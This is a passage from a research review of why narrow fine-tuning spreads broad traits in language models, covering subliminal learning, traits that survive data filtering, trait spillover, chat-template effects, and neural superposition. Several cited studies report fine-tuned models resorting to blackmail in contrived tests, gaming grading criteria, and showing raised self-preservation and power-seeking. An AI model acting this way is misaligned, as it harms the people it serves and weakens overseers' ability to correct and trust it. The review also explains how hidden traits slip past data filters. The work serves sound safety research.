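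Feng and colleagues attribute both results to regularization, meaning anything that discourages a complicated fit to the training data. A student can memorize individual sequences, or it can learn the general change that made the teacher write them. Low rank favors the general change, and so does a larger dataset, which is harder to memorize. To test this further, they penalized large weights in a rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 sequences. The adapter had barely picked up the preference without the penalty, but with it, transfer was at least about as strong as in an ordinary rank-8 adapter.

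These results show that LoRA isn't necessary for the trait to spread, but they also limit what overlap can explain. Every run started from the same pretrained Qwen model, with the same overlaps, yet the preference for cats ranged from 3% to 87% among runs with the same amount of data. Overlap may make a general change possible, but the training method largely determines whether the student learns it. Measuring superposition before fine-tuning would therefore not be enough to predict the amount of spillover.

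### Traits that survive data filtering

If traits can spread through unrelated data, deleting the examples that display a trait may not stop it from spreading. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) describes cases where this kind of filtering failed in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. It covers three traits of Gemini models: distress when a user repeatedly tells the model it is wrong, doubt that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test.

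The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied only the source of the answers. The fine-tuned model doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but these traits did not persist when the answers came from Olmo's own training data. Distress depended more on the choice of prompts than on which model answered them.

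They then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the ones from Olmo's data removed the doubt about the year, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to the 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Deletion leaves the student with no training on such prompts, so it can still respond to them using what it learned from the other answers, whereas replacement trains it to respond differently.

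Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation because the student and the teacher had different initializations. The student doubted the date less often than its teacher but blackmailed more often, so the traits did not simply copy over.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found similar results with teachers and students from different model families. Training an Nvidia model on answers from Google's Gemma 4 raised its rate of blackmail from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts out of 20,000 left the rate at 26%, while having a Qwen model answer them instead cut it to 8.7%. In another test, a Llama model learned from Qwen to deny documented facts about topics that are politically sensitive in China. It denied about 1% of these facts before training and about 35% after, even though Conmy had removed the four answers out of 20,000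 that a classifier flagged as related to such topics.

Incidental overlap between features does not easily explain why traits transfer between separately pretrained models. The filtered answers may instead contain milder versions of the trait, or hints that a filter misses. Feng and colleagues report that such hints explain a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a trait such as a liking for the United Kingdom passes between models through ordinary answers that never mention the country.

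Another possibility is that the student takes on the character the answers suggest, as in Nadaf's inference account. Conmy tested a simple version by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma, but it expressed just as much distress. It could still have picked up a broader character without the name. Google DeepMind has not found which features of the remaining answers carry the traits, so it does not yet know whether the student is adopting a persona or generalizing from milder examples.

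## Behavioral tests and rival explanations

If narrow training spills over into other traits because features happen to overlap, the spillover should be arbitrary in content and about as strong from one trait to another as in reverse. Most experiments on emergent misalignment cannot test this, because they train on harmful data and test only for harm. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured spillover in both directions between 24 traits, most of them harmless, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*.

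### Spillover between 24 traits

The traits include narcissism, power-seeking, agreeableness, certainty and a concern for beauty. Each has 50 training questions and at least 100 test questions, and a language model scores how strongly an answer shows the trait. To separate the traits, the researchers also scored every example answer on all the other traits and replaced questions whose answers differed on several of them.

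The researchers strengthened one trait at a time in the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from 50 example answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the judge's scores. They also tried prompting the model, either by asking for the trait or by giving examples of it. The spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score when they strengthen A, in units of B's standard deviation.

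Across all the methods, the other traits changed on average by about a quarter as much as the target did (median ratio 0.27). Two random directions in a residual stream 4,096 wide typically overlap by about 0.016. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, and random error inflates the average change, but chance overlaps between single directions can't easily explain a difference this large.

Hunter and colleagues then compared ways to forecast the spillover from supervised fine-tuning:

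| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with measured spillover |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 (best version) | about 0.35 |
| Training on data meant to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
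| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |
| Symmetry | 0.18 |

The symmetry forecast uses the measured effect of B on A to predict the effect of A on B. It was the worst forecast for supervised fine-tuning, but for GRPO it scored 0.56, second only to the forecast based on the same training on other models (0.63).

### What could hide symmetry

A correlation of 0.18 is weaker evidence than it appears against accounts based on overlapping directions, including a shared feature. The formula $a(w_i \cdot w_j)$ gives equal spillover only when training changes each target trait by the same amount. If two traits overlap by 0.3 and training raises one by 3 units and the other by 1, the spillovers are 0.9 and 0.3. Spillover did grow with the change in the target trait (correlation 0.45), and the symmetry forecast does not correct for this.

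Fine-tuning also shifted some traits in much the same way whatever the target was, an effect Hunter and colleagues call drift. Qwen3.5-9B claimed sentience more often, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. Its drift correlated strongly (0.88) with the difference between the base model and the chat model, which suggests that almost any fine-tuning undoes part of the chat training.

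Drift breaks symmetry because it depends only on the trait that changes. Suppose each measured spillover is a sum,

$$S(A \to B) = d_B + s_{AB} + \text{noise},$$

where $d_B$ is the drift of trait B and $s_{AB} = s_{BA}$ is a symmetric part. If the parts are independent, the correlation between $S(A \to B)$ and $S(B \to A)$ is the symmetric part's share of the total variance. Drift forecasts spillover at 0.58, so it accounts for roughly a third of the variance. The three models agree with one another at about 0.69, so at least 69% of the variance is not noise. That leaves at least 35% that is neither drift nor noise. If all of it were symmetric, the symmetry forecast should have reached 0.35 or more. This is a rough calculation, since it treats rank correlations as ordinary ones, but it suggests that drift and noise don't explain the whole failure.

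The training answers could explain some of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of them, and an answer written to show one trait also hints at others. These hints need not be symmetric, since the cooperative answers might sound punitive even if the punitive answers don't sound cooperative. In an earlier experiment by the same team, a Llama model trained on another model's ordinary answers moved toward that model's traits, strongly for one source model (correlation 0.90) and weakly for another (0.38). GRPO doesn't train on example answers, which may be why its spillover is more symmetric.

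Another limit is that the researchers trained each combination of trait, method and model only once. Also, a trait near the top or bottom of its scale can move in only one direction, and the researchers excluded only the clearest of these cases.

Some of the asymmetry is probably real. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Training for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, while training for power-seeking raised spitefulness by 0.12. Such gaps could arise if one kind of training pushed the model harder than the other, though to explain the narcissism result it would have to push about seven times as hard.

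Overlap predicts the GRPO result, but so does a shared feature. The result could also come from the judge. If the judge tends to score an answer similarly on two traits, rewarding either trait will raise the score for the other, whatever the model's internal geometry.

### Spillovers that recur across models

Training for some harmless traits raised worrying ones in all three models. Training a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by an average of 1.10. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

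The two Qwen models share their pretraining, so they also share most of their chance overlaps between features. If those overlaps caused the spillover, Nemotron should agree with the Qwen models on the direction of a change only about half the time. Hunter and colleagues picked these examples from hundreds of pairs, so a few agreements would mean little. The overall correlation of 0.71 between models is better evidence, though for supervised fine-tuning it could partly reflect the identical training answers. The correlation of 0.63 for GRPO is harder to explain that way because each model wrote its own answers, although the questions and the judge were the same. Chance overlap is therefore unlikely to cause most of this spillover. It could still come from related features that separate models place close together, or from a shared feature.

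Spillover from training on one trait does not always match what people would expect from the traits' meanings. Cooperation training lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, the opposite of what human psychology suggests. Drift probably explains part of this, since training on other traits raised Qwen3.5-9B's compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average. Spillover can look arbitrary and still recur across models, so an unexpected effect alone is poor evidence for incidental overlap between features.

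Hunter and colleagues also looked for the traits inside an earlier model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They fine-tuned it separately on each of 24 traits and measured how each run shifted the average activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosine similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84, mainly because all the shifts shared a component. After the researchers removed that component, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in their activations than random pairs. This counts against the simplest geometric account, in which the overlap between two directions predicts the behavior. But the researchers measured the shifts on neutral prompts, so they may have missed directions that matter only when a question concerns the trait.

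### A general change that is easier to learn

Several explanations of broad generalization don't require unrelated features to overlap. One is that a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues based this claim on measures of efficiency and stability.

A linear example shows how a general solution can be more efficient. Suppose every training input has a part of size $s$ that all conversations share and a perpendicular part of size $t$ that is specific to the topic. Training has to find weights that respond to these inputs with strength 1. The smallest weight vector that does so has squared length $1/(s^2+t^2)$, and on a conversation about something else it responds with strength

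$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+t^2}.$$

With $s = 2$ and $t = 1$, 80% of the trained response carries over. Weights that respond only to the topic have squared length $1/t^2$, five times that of the broad solution. In this linear case, gradient descent starting from zero change finds the smallest solution, so it reaches the broad one unless the data penalize it. The two parts of the input are perpendicular, so the result does not depend on superposition.

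*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also reports a search for narrower solutions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better alignment on other topics. The alignment gap in such pairs reached 19 points out of 100 with 24 test questions but was at most about 4 with 200 or more, so the larger gaps were probably noise. The search was limited because a schedule changes the path training takes but not its objective.

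The same researchers tested whether similarity between prompts predicts how the change spreads. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of each test prompt's activation lay in the main directions of the training prompts. The larger that share, the more the test prompt later shifted in the same way as the training prompts. In a middle layer, the share explained about 84% of the variation between test prompts, compared with 3% for random directions. The relationship was much weaker in the last layer (26%) and when they averaged over all of a prompt's tokens (25%). The reading factor in the weight-update formula predicts this pattern. But the prompts may be similar either because they share features or because different features overlap, and this measurement can't distinguish the two.

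The easy-solution account competes with superposition as an explanation of when the new behavior appears, but it explains less about what that behavior is. A general change is easy to learn only if the model already has a direction that produces bad financial advice, contempt for people and the other new behaviors together. Incidental overlap between features could help create such a direction, although a feature for malicious characters would do so more directly.

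### Behavior attached to the chat template

Chat software wraps each user message in a template before the model processes it. The template has a prefix, which usually includes a default system prompt, and a postfix that opens the assistant's reply. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that fine-tuning attaches the new behavior to these shared tokens, which then carry it into every other conversation.

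They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on incorrect financial advice and tested them on general questions. In each test they replaced ten tokens in one part of the prompt with similar ones, such as a capitalized version of the same word. The average alignment scores, out of 100, were:

| Part of the prompt changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 40.8 |
| Prefix | 73.2 | 65.5 |
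| User's message | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Postfix | 44.2 | 49.5 |

In one example, the user says only that they feel bored, and the misaligned Llama model recommends cryptocurrency as a quick way to make money. After small changes to the dates and labels in the prefix, the model suggests online games instead. But replacing the user's message with random tokens left the model about as misaligned as before.

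In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues changed the misaligned model's keys and values, the vectors that a transformer computes for each token and uses through attention when processing later tokens. They replaced the prefix tokens' keys and values with those from before fine-tuning. The alignment score rose from 40.8 to 90.4 for Llama and from 39.7 to 86.5 for Qwen. The prefix comes before the user's question, and attention does not use later tokens, so the prefix's keys and values cannot depend on the question. Part of the push toward misalignment must therefore be present before the model processes the question.

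The effect also occurs without a LoRA adapter. After full fine-tuning of two smaller models, restoring the prefix raised scores from 49.1 to 80.6 in one and from 53.1 to 89.6 in the other. Subliminal learning gave a similar result with an adapter that was active only at the word "Qwen".

Misalignment sometimes depends on the postfix rather than the prefix. In Qwen3-8B, which has no default system prompt, restoring the prefix did nothing, but restoring the postfix reversed the misalignment. The behavior also seemed to depend on the postfix in Llama and Qwen2.5 when Zhao and colleagues trained them without any prefix. Parts of the prompt outside the template can matter too. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each question, a misaligned model's answers to the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale of harmfulness.

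Restoring the prefix may also do more than remove a learned bias, because the system prompt inside it can itself affect behavior. Restoring the original states raised Llama's score from 28.7 to 86.3 when the prompt described a helpful assistant, but only from 27.6 to 42.6 when it instructed the model to be harmful. Explicit instructions cannot explain the recovery in the main experiment, however, because Llama's default system prompt contains only two dates. A useful test would be to give the original model the misaligned model's prefix states and see whether it becomes malicious.

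#### TReFT

Zhao and colleagues turned the idea into a remedy called Token-Regularized Fine-Tuning (TReFT). It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the keys and values of the prefix tokens move away from their original values $k^0$ and $v^0$:

$$\lambda \cdot \text{average}\left(\frac{\lVert k-k^0\rVert^2}{\lVert k^0\rVert^2} + \frac{\lVert v-v^0\rVert^2}{\lVert v^0\rVert^2}\right).$$

The average runs over prefix tokens and layers, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn the new behavior, but it has to attach that behavior to the user's message.

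For Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad legal advice, TReFT raised alignment on general questions from 47.5 to 85.6. Alignment on legal questions rose only from 13.3 to 27.7, so the model still learned most of the intended bad advice. Mixing in good examples from other fields gave 64.1 on general questions and 15.3 on legal ones. Applying the penalty to every token gave 91.5 and 76.9, largely preventing the model from learning the bad advice. On a combined measure of narrow learning and general alignment, TReFT did better than both ordinary fine-tuning and mixing in good examples in 15 of 16 combinations of model and topic.

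TReFT also limited the spread of harmless behaviors. A model trained to refuse financial questions refused 91% of unrelated questions after ordinary fine-tuning and 47% with TReFT. In another test, Llama learned to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase. Its answers to general questions shrank to an average of 17 words, and their alignment score fell to 59.1, although the training data contained nothing malicious. Restoring the prefix brought the average back to 253 words and the score to 91.8. A drop in alignment score can therefore reflect a change of style. Response length also distorted the first results in *An Emergent Mirage*.

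The piggyback hypothesis is a strong competitor to incidental overlap as an explanation of which inputs trigger the weight update. Changes learned at a prefix carry over in full to other prompts with an identical prefix, so a wider network would not prevent the spread. But the hypothesis does not explain what the prefix carries. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it may be a persona, though it could also be a bundle of features that overlap by chance.

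TReFT can help examine that. If strengthening bad financial advice also strengthens contempt through overlapping directions, a TReFT model should still show contempt in conversations about money, where the trained behavior remains active. If bad advice is its only fault in those conversations, overlap on the writing side is probably weak.

### Which cue gets the credit

A model could connect a new behavior with cues other than the chat template. Training data usually don't determine which cue matters, but adding harmless examples can. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

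The same happened with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations, and GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt asking for answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% when 20% of the data was insecure code. The model had still learned broad misalignment, but the behavior depended on signs of code.

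Format can act as a cue in the same way. Li and colleagues found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut emergent misalignment by an average of 52.5% without changing the content. Rewriting advice as code may have this effect because the model associates the behavior with code, and the test questions look like ordinary chat. It is harder to explain this way why rewriting code as advice also reduces misalignment.

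#### Harmless data that strengthen a trait

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where a trait appears only after someone adds harmless data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on those lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists from the same model without the German instruction, written for users with other names or none. A student trained on the combined lists answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else.

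Longer training on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many such lists led to German in at most 4% of answers. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

The same pattern appeared outside subliminal learning. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples of outdated bird names, again for a user named Michael. At most 10% of its answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. A small image classifier trained on 500 mislabeled digits with a white patch in the corner classified 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits of the same kinds without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

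Misalignment followed the same pattern, but less strongly. Clarke and colleagues used examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, under a system prompt that told it to do whatever passed the grading. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only a fifth of the examples showed gaming and the rest were the model's own ordinary answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal assistant prompt, it stayed at 4.5%.

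#### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain these results with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. Let $\beta_T$ be the credit that the task gets for the trait (here, continuing lists of numbers) and $\beta_M$ the credit that the name Michael gets. With $n_p$ examples that carry the trait and $n_c$ harmless ones, the model amounts to minimizing

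$$n_p(1-\beta_T-\beta_M)^2 + (a+q\,n_c)\,\beta_T^2 + c\,\beta_M^2.$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ set the penalties on the two kinds of credit, and $q$ says how closely the harmless examples resemble the others, from 0 to 1. A name is a small part of a prompt, so a response to it needs larger weights and $c$ is much larger than $a$. The solution is

$$\beta_M = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

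With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1500$, the 5,000 examples alone give the name a credit of 0.03 and the task a credit of 0.96. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the task, so the student answers in English. Adding 100,000 closely matching harmless examples shows that the task alone does not call for the trait, and the name's credit rises to 0.76.

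This also suggests why the effects of narrow training sometimes spread widely and sometimes don't. The trait appears wherever the credited cue does. If training credits the list format, ordinary conversation is unaffected, but if it credits something present in every chat, such as the template, the trait appears everywhere. In one of the paper's experiments, risky financial advice made a student misaligned on every prompt, but after the researchers added a trigger and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only with the trigger.

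The regression leaves some results unexplained. With 50,000 or more German-teacher examples, the small Gemma model learned the trait without any harmless data, even though the formula keeps the name's credit near 0.03 regardless of the number of examples. The optimizer also matters, since Gemma never learned to answer Michael in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual AdamW. Apart from the image classifier, the experiments cover only two small language models, nearly always with LoRA adapters.

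Credit assignment is compatible with superposition. It explains when a trait appears, but not why lists of numbers can transmit a tendency to speak German. Feature overlap may well explain that, but overlap alone cannot predict whether the trait appears, because the student that learned German and the one that didn't differed only in the harmless data.

The control prompts are some evidence against leakage on the reading side. Features for first names probably overlap more than unrelated features do, because names occur in similar contexts. Yet the German answers did not spread from Michael to other names, including two that never appeared in training. Either those overlaps are small or later layers filter them out.

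## How much superposition real networks contain

Incidental overlap can cause spillover only if trained language models pack unrelated features into the same space. Toy networks do this when they have too few dimensions, and many interpretability researchers assumed that large models do too, largely because single neurons looked hard to interpret. Anthropic concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that he and other researchers had misread the evidence. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

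### The early evidence reread

The first reported example of superposition in a real network came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons until later neurons read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. He attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit that appears to store a feature this way.

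By Shi and colleagues' definition, the car feature could be in superposition even if the network never uses it. But in that case, the circuit would be poor evidence that training packs features together to save space.

The last layer of InceptionV1 also seemed to be evidence for superposition, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to weak interpretability tools and to architectural problems that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network with newer design changes meant to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret.

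Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one car neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The superposition account would predict that neurons in the smaller versions combine unrelated things, which he did not find. Similarly, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues merged features that tend to occur together when dimensions were very scarce. Cammarata's result is compatible with crowding, but it suggests that crowding mostly merges related concepts. However, it comes from an image classifier without a residual stream and depends on judgments about what counts as easy to interpret.

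### Neurons with one main job

Cammarata gives preliminary figures for one language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation in this model can be positive or negative, and he counts the two signs, or poles, separately. Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using an older model and older tools.

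The 90% figure depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Cammarata calls it a rough pointer, included because early reviewers wanted a number. His tool also made mistakes. Because it used only earlier text, it listed unrelated functions for a Titanic neuron that was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

Counting the poles separately can also hide superposition. Suppose the positive pole of a neuron stands for feature 1 and the negative pole for an unrelated feature 2, so that the neuron's activation is

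$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

Shi and colleagues work through this case. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time and off otherwise, a decoder that uses a ReLU for each sign accounts for about 99% of the variation in both features. It fails only when both are on at once. Each pole represents only one feature, but the two features point in exactly opposite directions, so training that strengthens one weakens the other. Scoring each pole separately cannot show how often this happens. That would require checking whether the two features represented by the same neuron are related.

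### Recursive generalization

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins responding to concepts neighboring the one it already detects, and then to neighbors of those concepts. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the letter pair and the phrase were an arbitrary mixture.

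One can test this idea against superposition by looking at a neuron's weak activations. Chance interference should make a neuron respond weakly to text unrelated to its main topic. But according to Cammarata, the Titanic neuron responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. These are chosen examples, though one could run the same comparison on a random sample of neurons.

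*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reported more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward networks, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one role that far outweighed the others.

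AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they define a neuron's role by the circuits it takes part in and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. That is reasonable for explaining a computation but less suited to predicting spillover, where it matters whether two unrelated topics depend on the same neuron. For example, they describe a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes. The link could come from chance, Colorado's weather, or the "-ado" ending that "Colorado" and "tornado" share.

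*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also supports the use of neurons. It found that about 200 neurons are enough for Llama 3.1 8B to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". The model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb when all other neurons were held at their average values, and lost almost all of it when only those 200 were. This circuit was as compact as circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents.

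Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, which supports the same conclusion. They also report that making a model state a fact wrongly usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

None of this shows that different behaviors use different neurons. Arora's team tested whether 200 neurons are enough for one task, but other tasks could use the same neurons. The 1% figure counts only concepts added at the same moment, so it doesn't rule out neurons that help with two unrelated topics on different occasions.

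### Sparsity in larger models

The ablation result came from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, asking how many neurons each one must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every family of dense models, which are models without experts:

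| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

According to the reply, Goodfire's model may also be less sparse than reported. Tigges and colleagues did not ablate one expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the required share to 12%.

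Some of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. A neuron measured only on legal text will look like a legal neuron, even if it would also respond to other text. Expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply to Goodfire's results.

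Fine-tuning can also change the router. If an expert starts to receive tokens that were rarely routed to it before, its neurons may respond in ways that no one would have noticed in the original model.

The rising count is good evidence that large models are not easy to read, but it gives little evidence about superposition, because a network could use a million neurons on each token and still give every feature its own direction.

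### The residual stream and the output layer

Even if each neuron responded to only one feature, the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream could still overlap. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of its 64 layers, or about 1.6 million in total, and its residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. The bound on total overlap implies that the squared cosines between one neuron's vector and the others in its layer add up to at least 4 on average.

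If nearly all of these neurons have a single job, as Cammarata describes, and the jobs are mostly different, the stream has to carry far more features than it has dimensions, which requires superposition. Some neurons probably write the same feature. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers could be adding to the same few features. But to avoid overlap between features altogether, 1.6 million neurons would have to share at most 5,120 features, which is hard to reconcile with neurons as specific as one for the Titanic.

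Arora and colleagues' results fit this division. They needed about 100 times as many components to describe the verb circuit using the individual numbers that feedforward layers add to the stream as they did using neurons. They suggest this is because the architecture singles out neurons but not the coordinates of the stream. Rotation alone could have the same effect, so the result does not prove that features overlap in the stream.

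Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes much the same position. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical transformer, provided the network is well trained and close to full capacity, but not in the neurons of its feedforward layers (also called MLP layers). One reason is that the stream needs compression much more. Another is noise. If $k$ features with random directions are active at equal strength in $m$ dimensions, the interference in any one reading is typically about

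$$\sqrt{k/m}$$

times as large as the signal. In the largest Gemma 3 model, whose stream is 5,376 wide, 215 active features would produce interference of 0.2. That model needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. If each of them wrote a different feature at the same strength, the interference from a single layer would be about 0.9, nearly as large as the signal. Most of those neurons must therefore write weakly or write features that others also write.

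Linsefors also doubts that correcting such errors would be worthwhile, and points to a Goodfire method for splitting a network's weights into simpler components. The method found fewer active components in the feedforward layers than there are neurons. Shi and colleagues caution that researchers have so far demonstrated such methods only on smaller models than those used for sparse autoencoders.

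Theory partly supports the distinction between stream and neurons. Shi and colleagues review work by Adler and Shavit on the difference between storing features and computing new ones. When only a few features are active at a time, the number that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. For certain families of logical tasks, the number of new features that a network of fixed depth can compute grows only about as fast as the square of its width. That is still more features than neurons, so the theory limits superposition in neurons but doesn't rule it out.

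Results from small trained networks are also mixed. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that this advantage vanished when they removed an extra linear component from the task. In a third study, networks trained on the usual squared error handled half of the features and ignored the others. When the loss weighted large errors more heavily, the networks handled all 100, with each feature spread over five to seven neurons. Language models are trained with neither loss, so these results do not show which pattern to expect in them.

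Overlap in the stream also produces interference weights between neurons with unrelated functions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) points out that these weights would exist even with a perfect set of features, because the network still has to write and read the features through a stream with too few dimensions. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the effective weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens. If fine-tuning makes two such features active together, the connection between them would be a place to look for accidental spillover.

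The output layer has no neurons, so its token vectors overlap no matter how little superposition the rest of the network contains, as they did in Madl's experiment with the word "seven".

### Direct measurements and proxies

The most direct evidence for superposition in language models also comes from the output layer, where a developer can read the token vectors straight from the weights instead of estimating them. Liu, Liu and Gore measured these vectors, but Shi and colleagues note that the measurements do not cover earlier layers. Liu, Liu and Gore also found that loss falls with width at a fitted exponent of 0.91, close to the value of 1 that strong superposition predicts in a toy model. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that interference limits the whole network.

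For the middle layers, Shi and colleagues propose a measure called the packing degree, which is the number of features that a single decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, divided by the number of dimensions. A value above 1 means the layer holds more usable features than it could if all their directions were perpendicular. Computing the packing degree requires knowing the features, which are mostly unknown in a trained model.

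In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues came fairly close to showing superposition in real language models. In the early layers of the Pythia models, they found neurons that responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, no single neuron was reliable, but the summed activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other sequences they observed. They took this as a sign of superposition. The result also counts against the view that each neuron has a single function, at least in early layers of older models. But they did not try to show that a layer held more features than neurons, and Shi and colleagues note that the neurons might instead be responding to finer features that the compound combines.

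Other estimates rely on proxies. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* calculates an effective number of features from how evenly activity is spread over a sparse autoencoder's latents. Another proxy is the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues describe how the two can give conflicting results for image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks. More robust networks had lower reconstruction error, which one team took as a sign of less superposition, but the effective number of features could rise with robustness. The autoencoder's own inaccuracies also affect both proxies.

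Coherent top-activating texts are weak evidence that a neuron represents a single feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the texts that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a real neuron. Tests that ablate neurons or predict their activity are more convincing. Neurons that respond to several features don't prove superposition either. Lecomte and colleagues found that, in small networks with at least one dimension per feature, random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron and training can leave them there.

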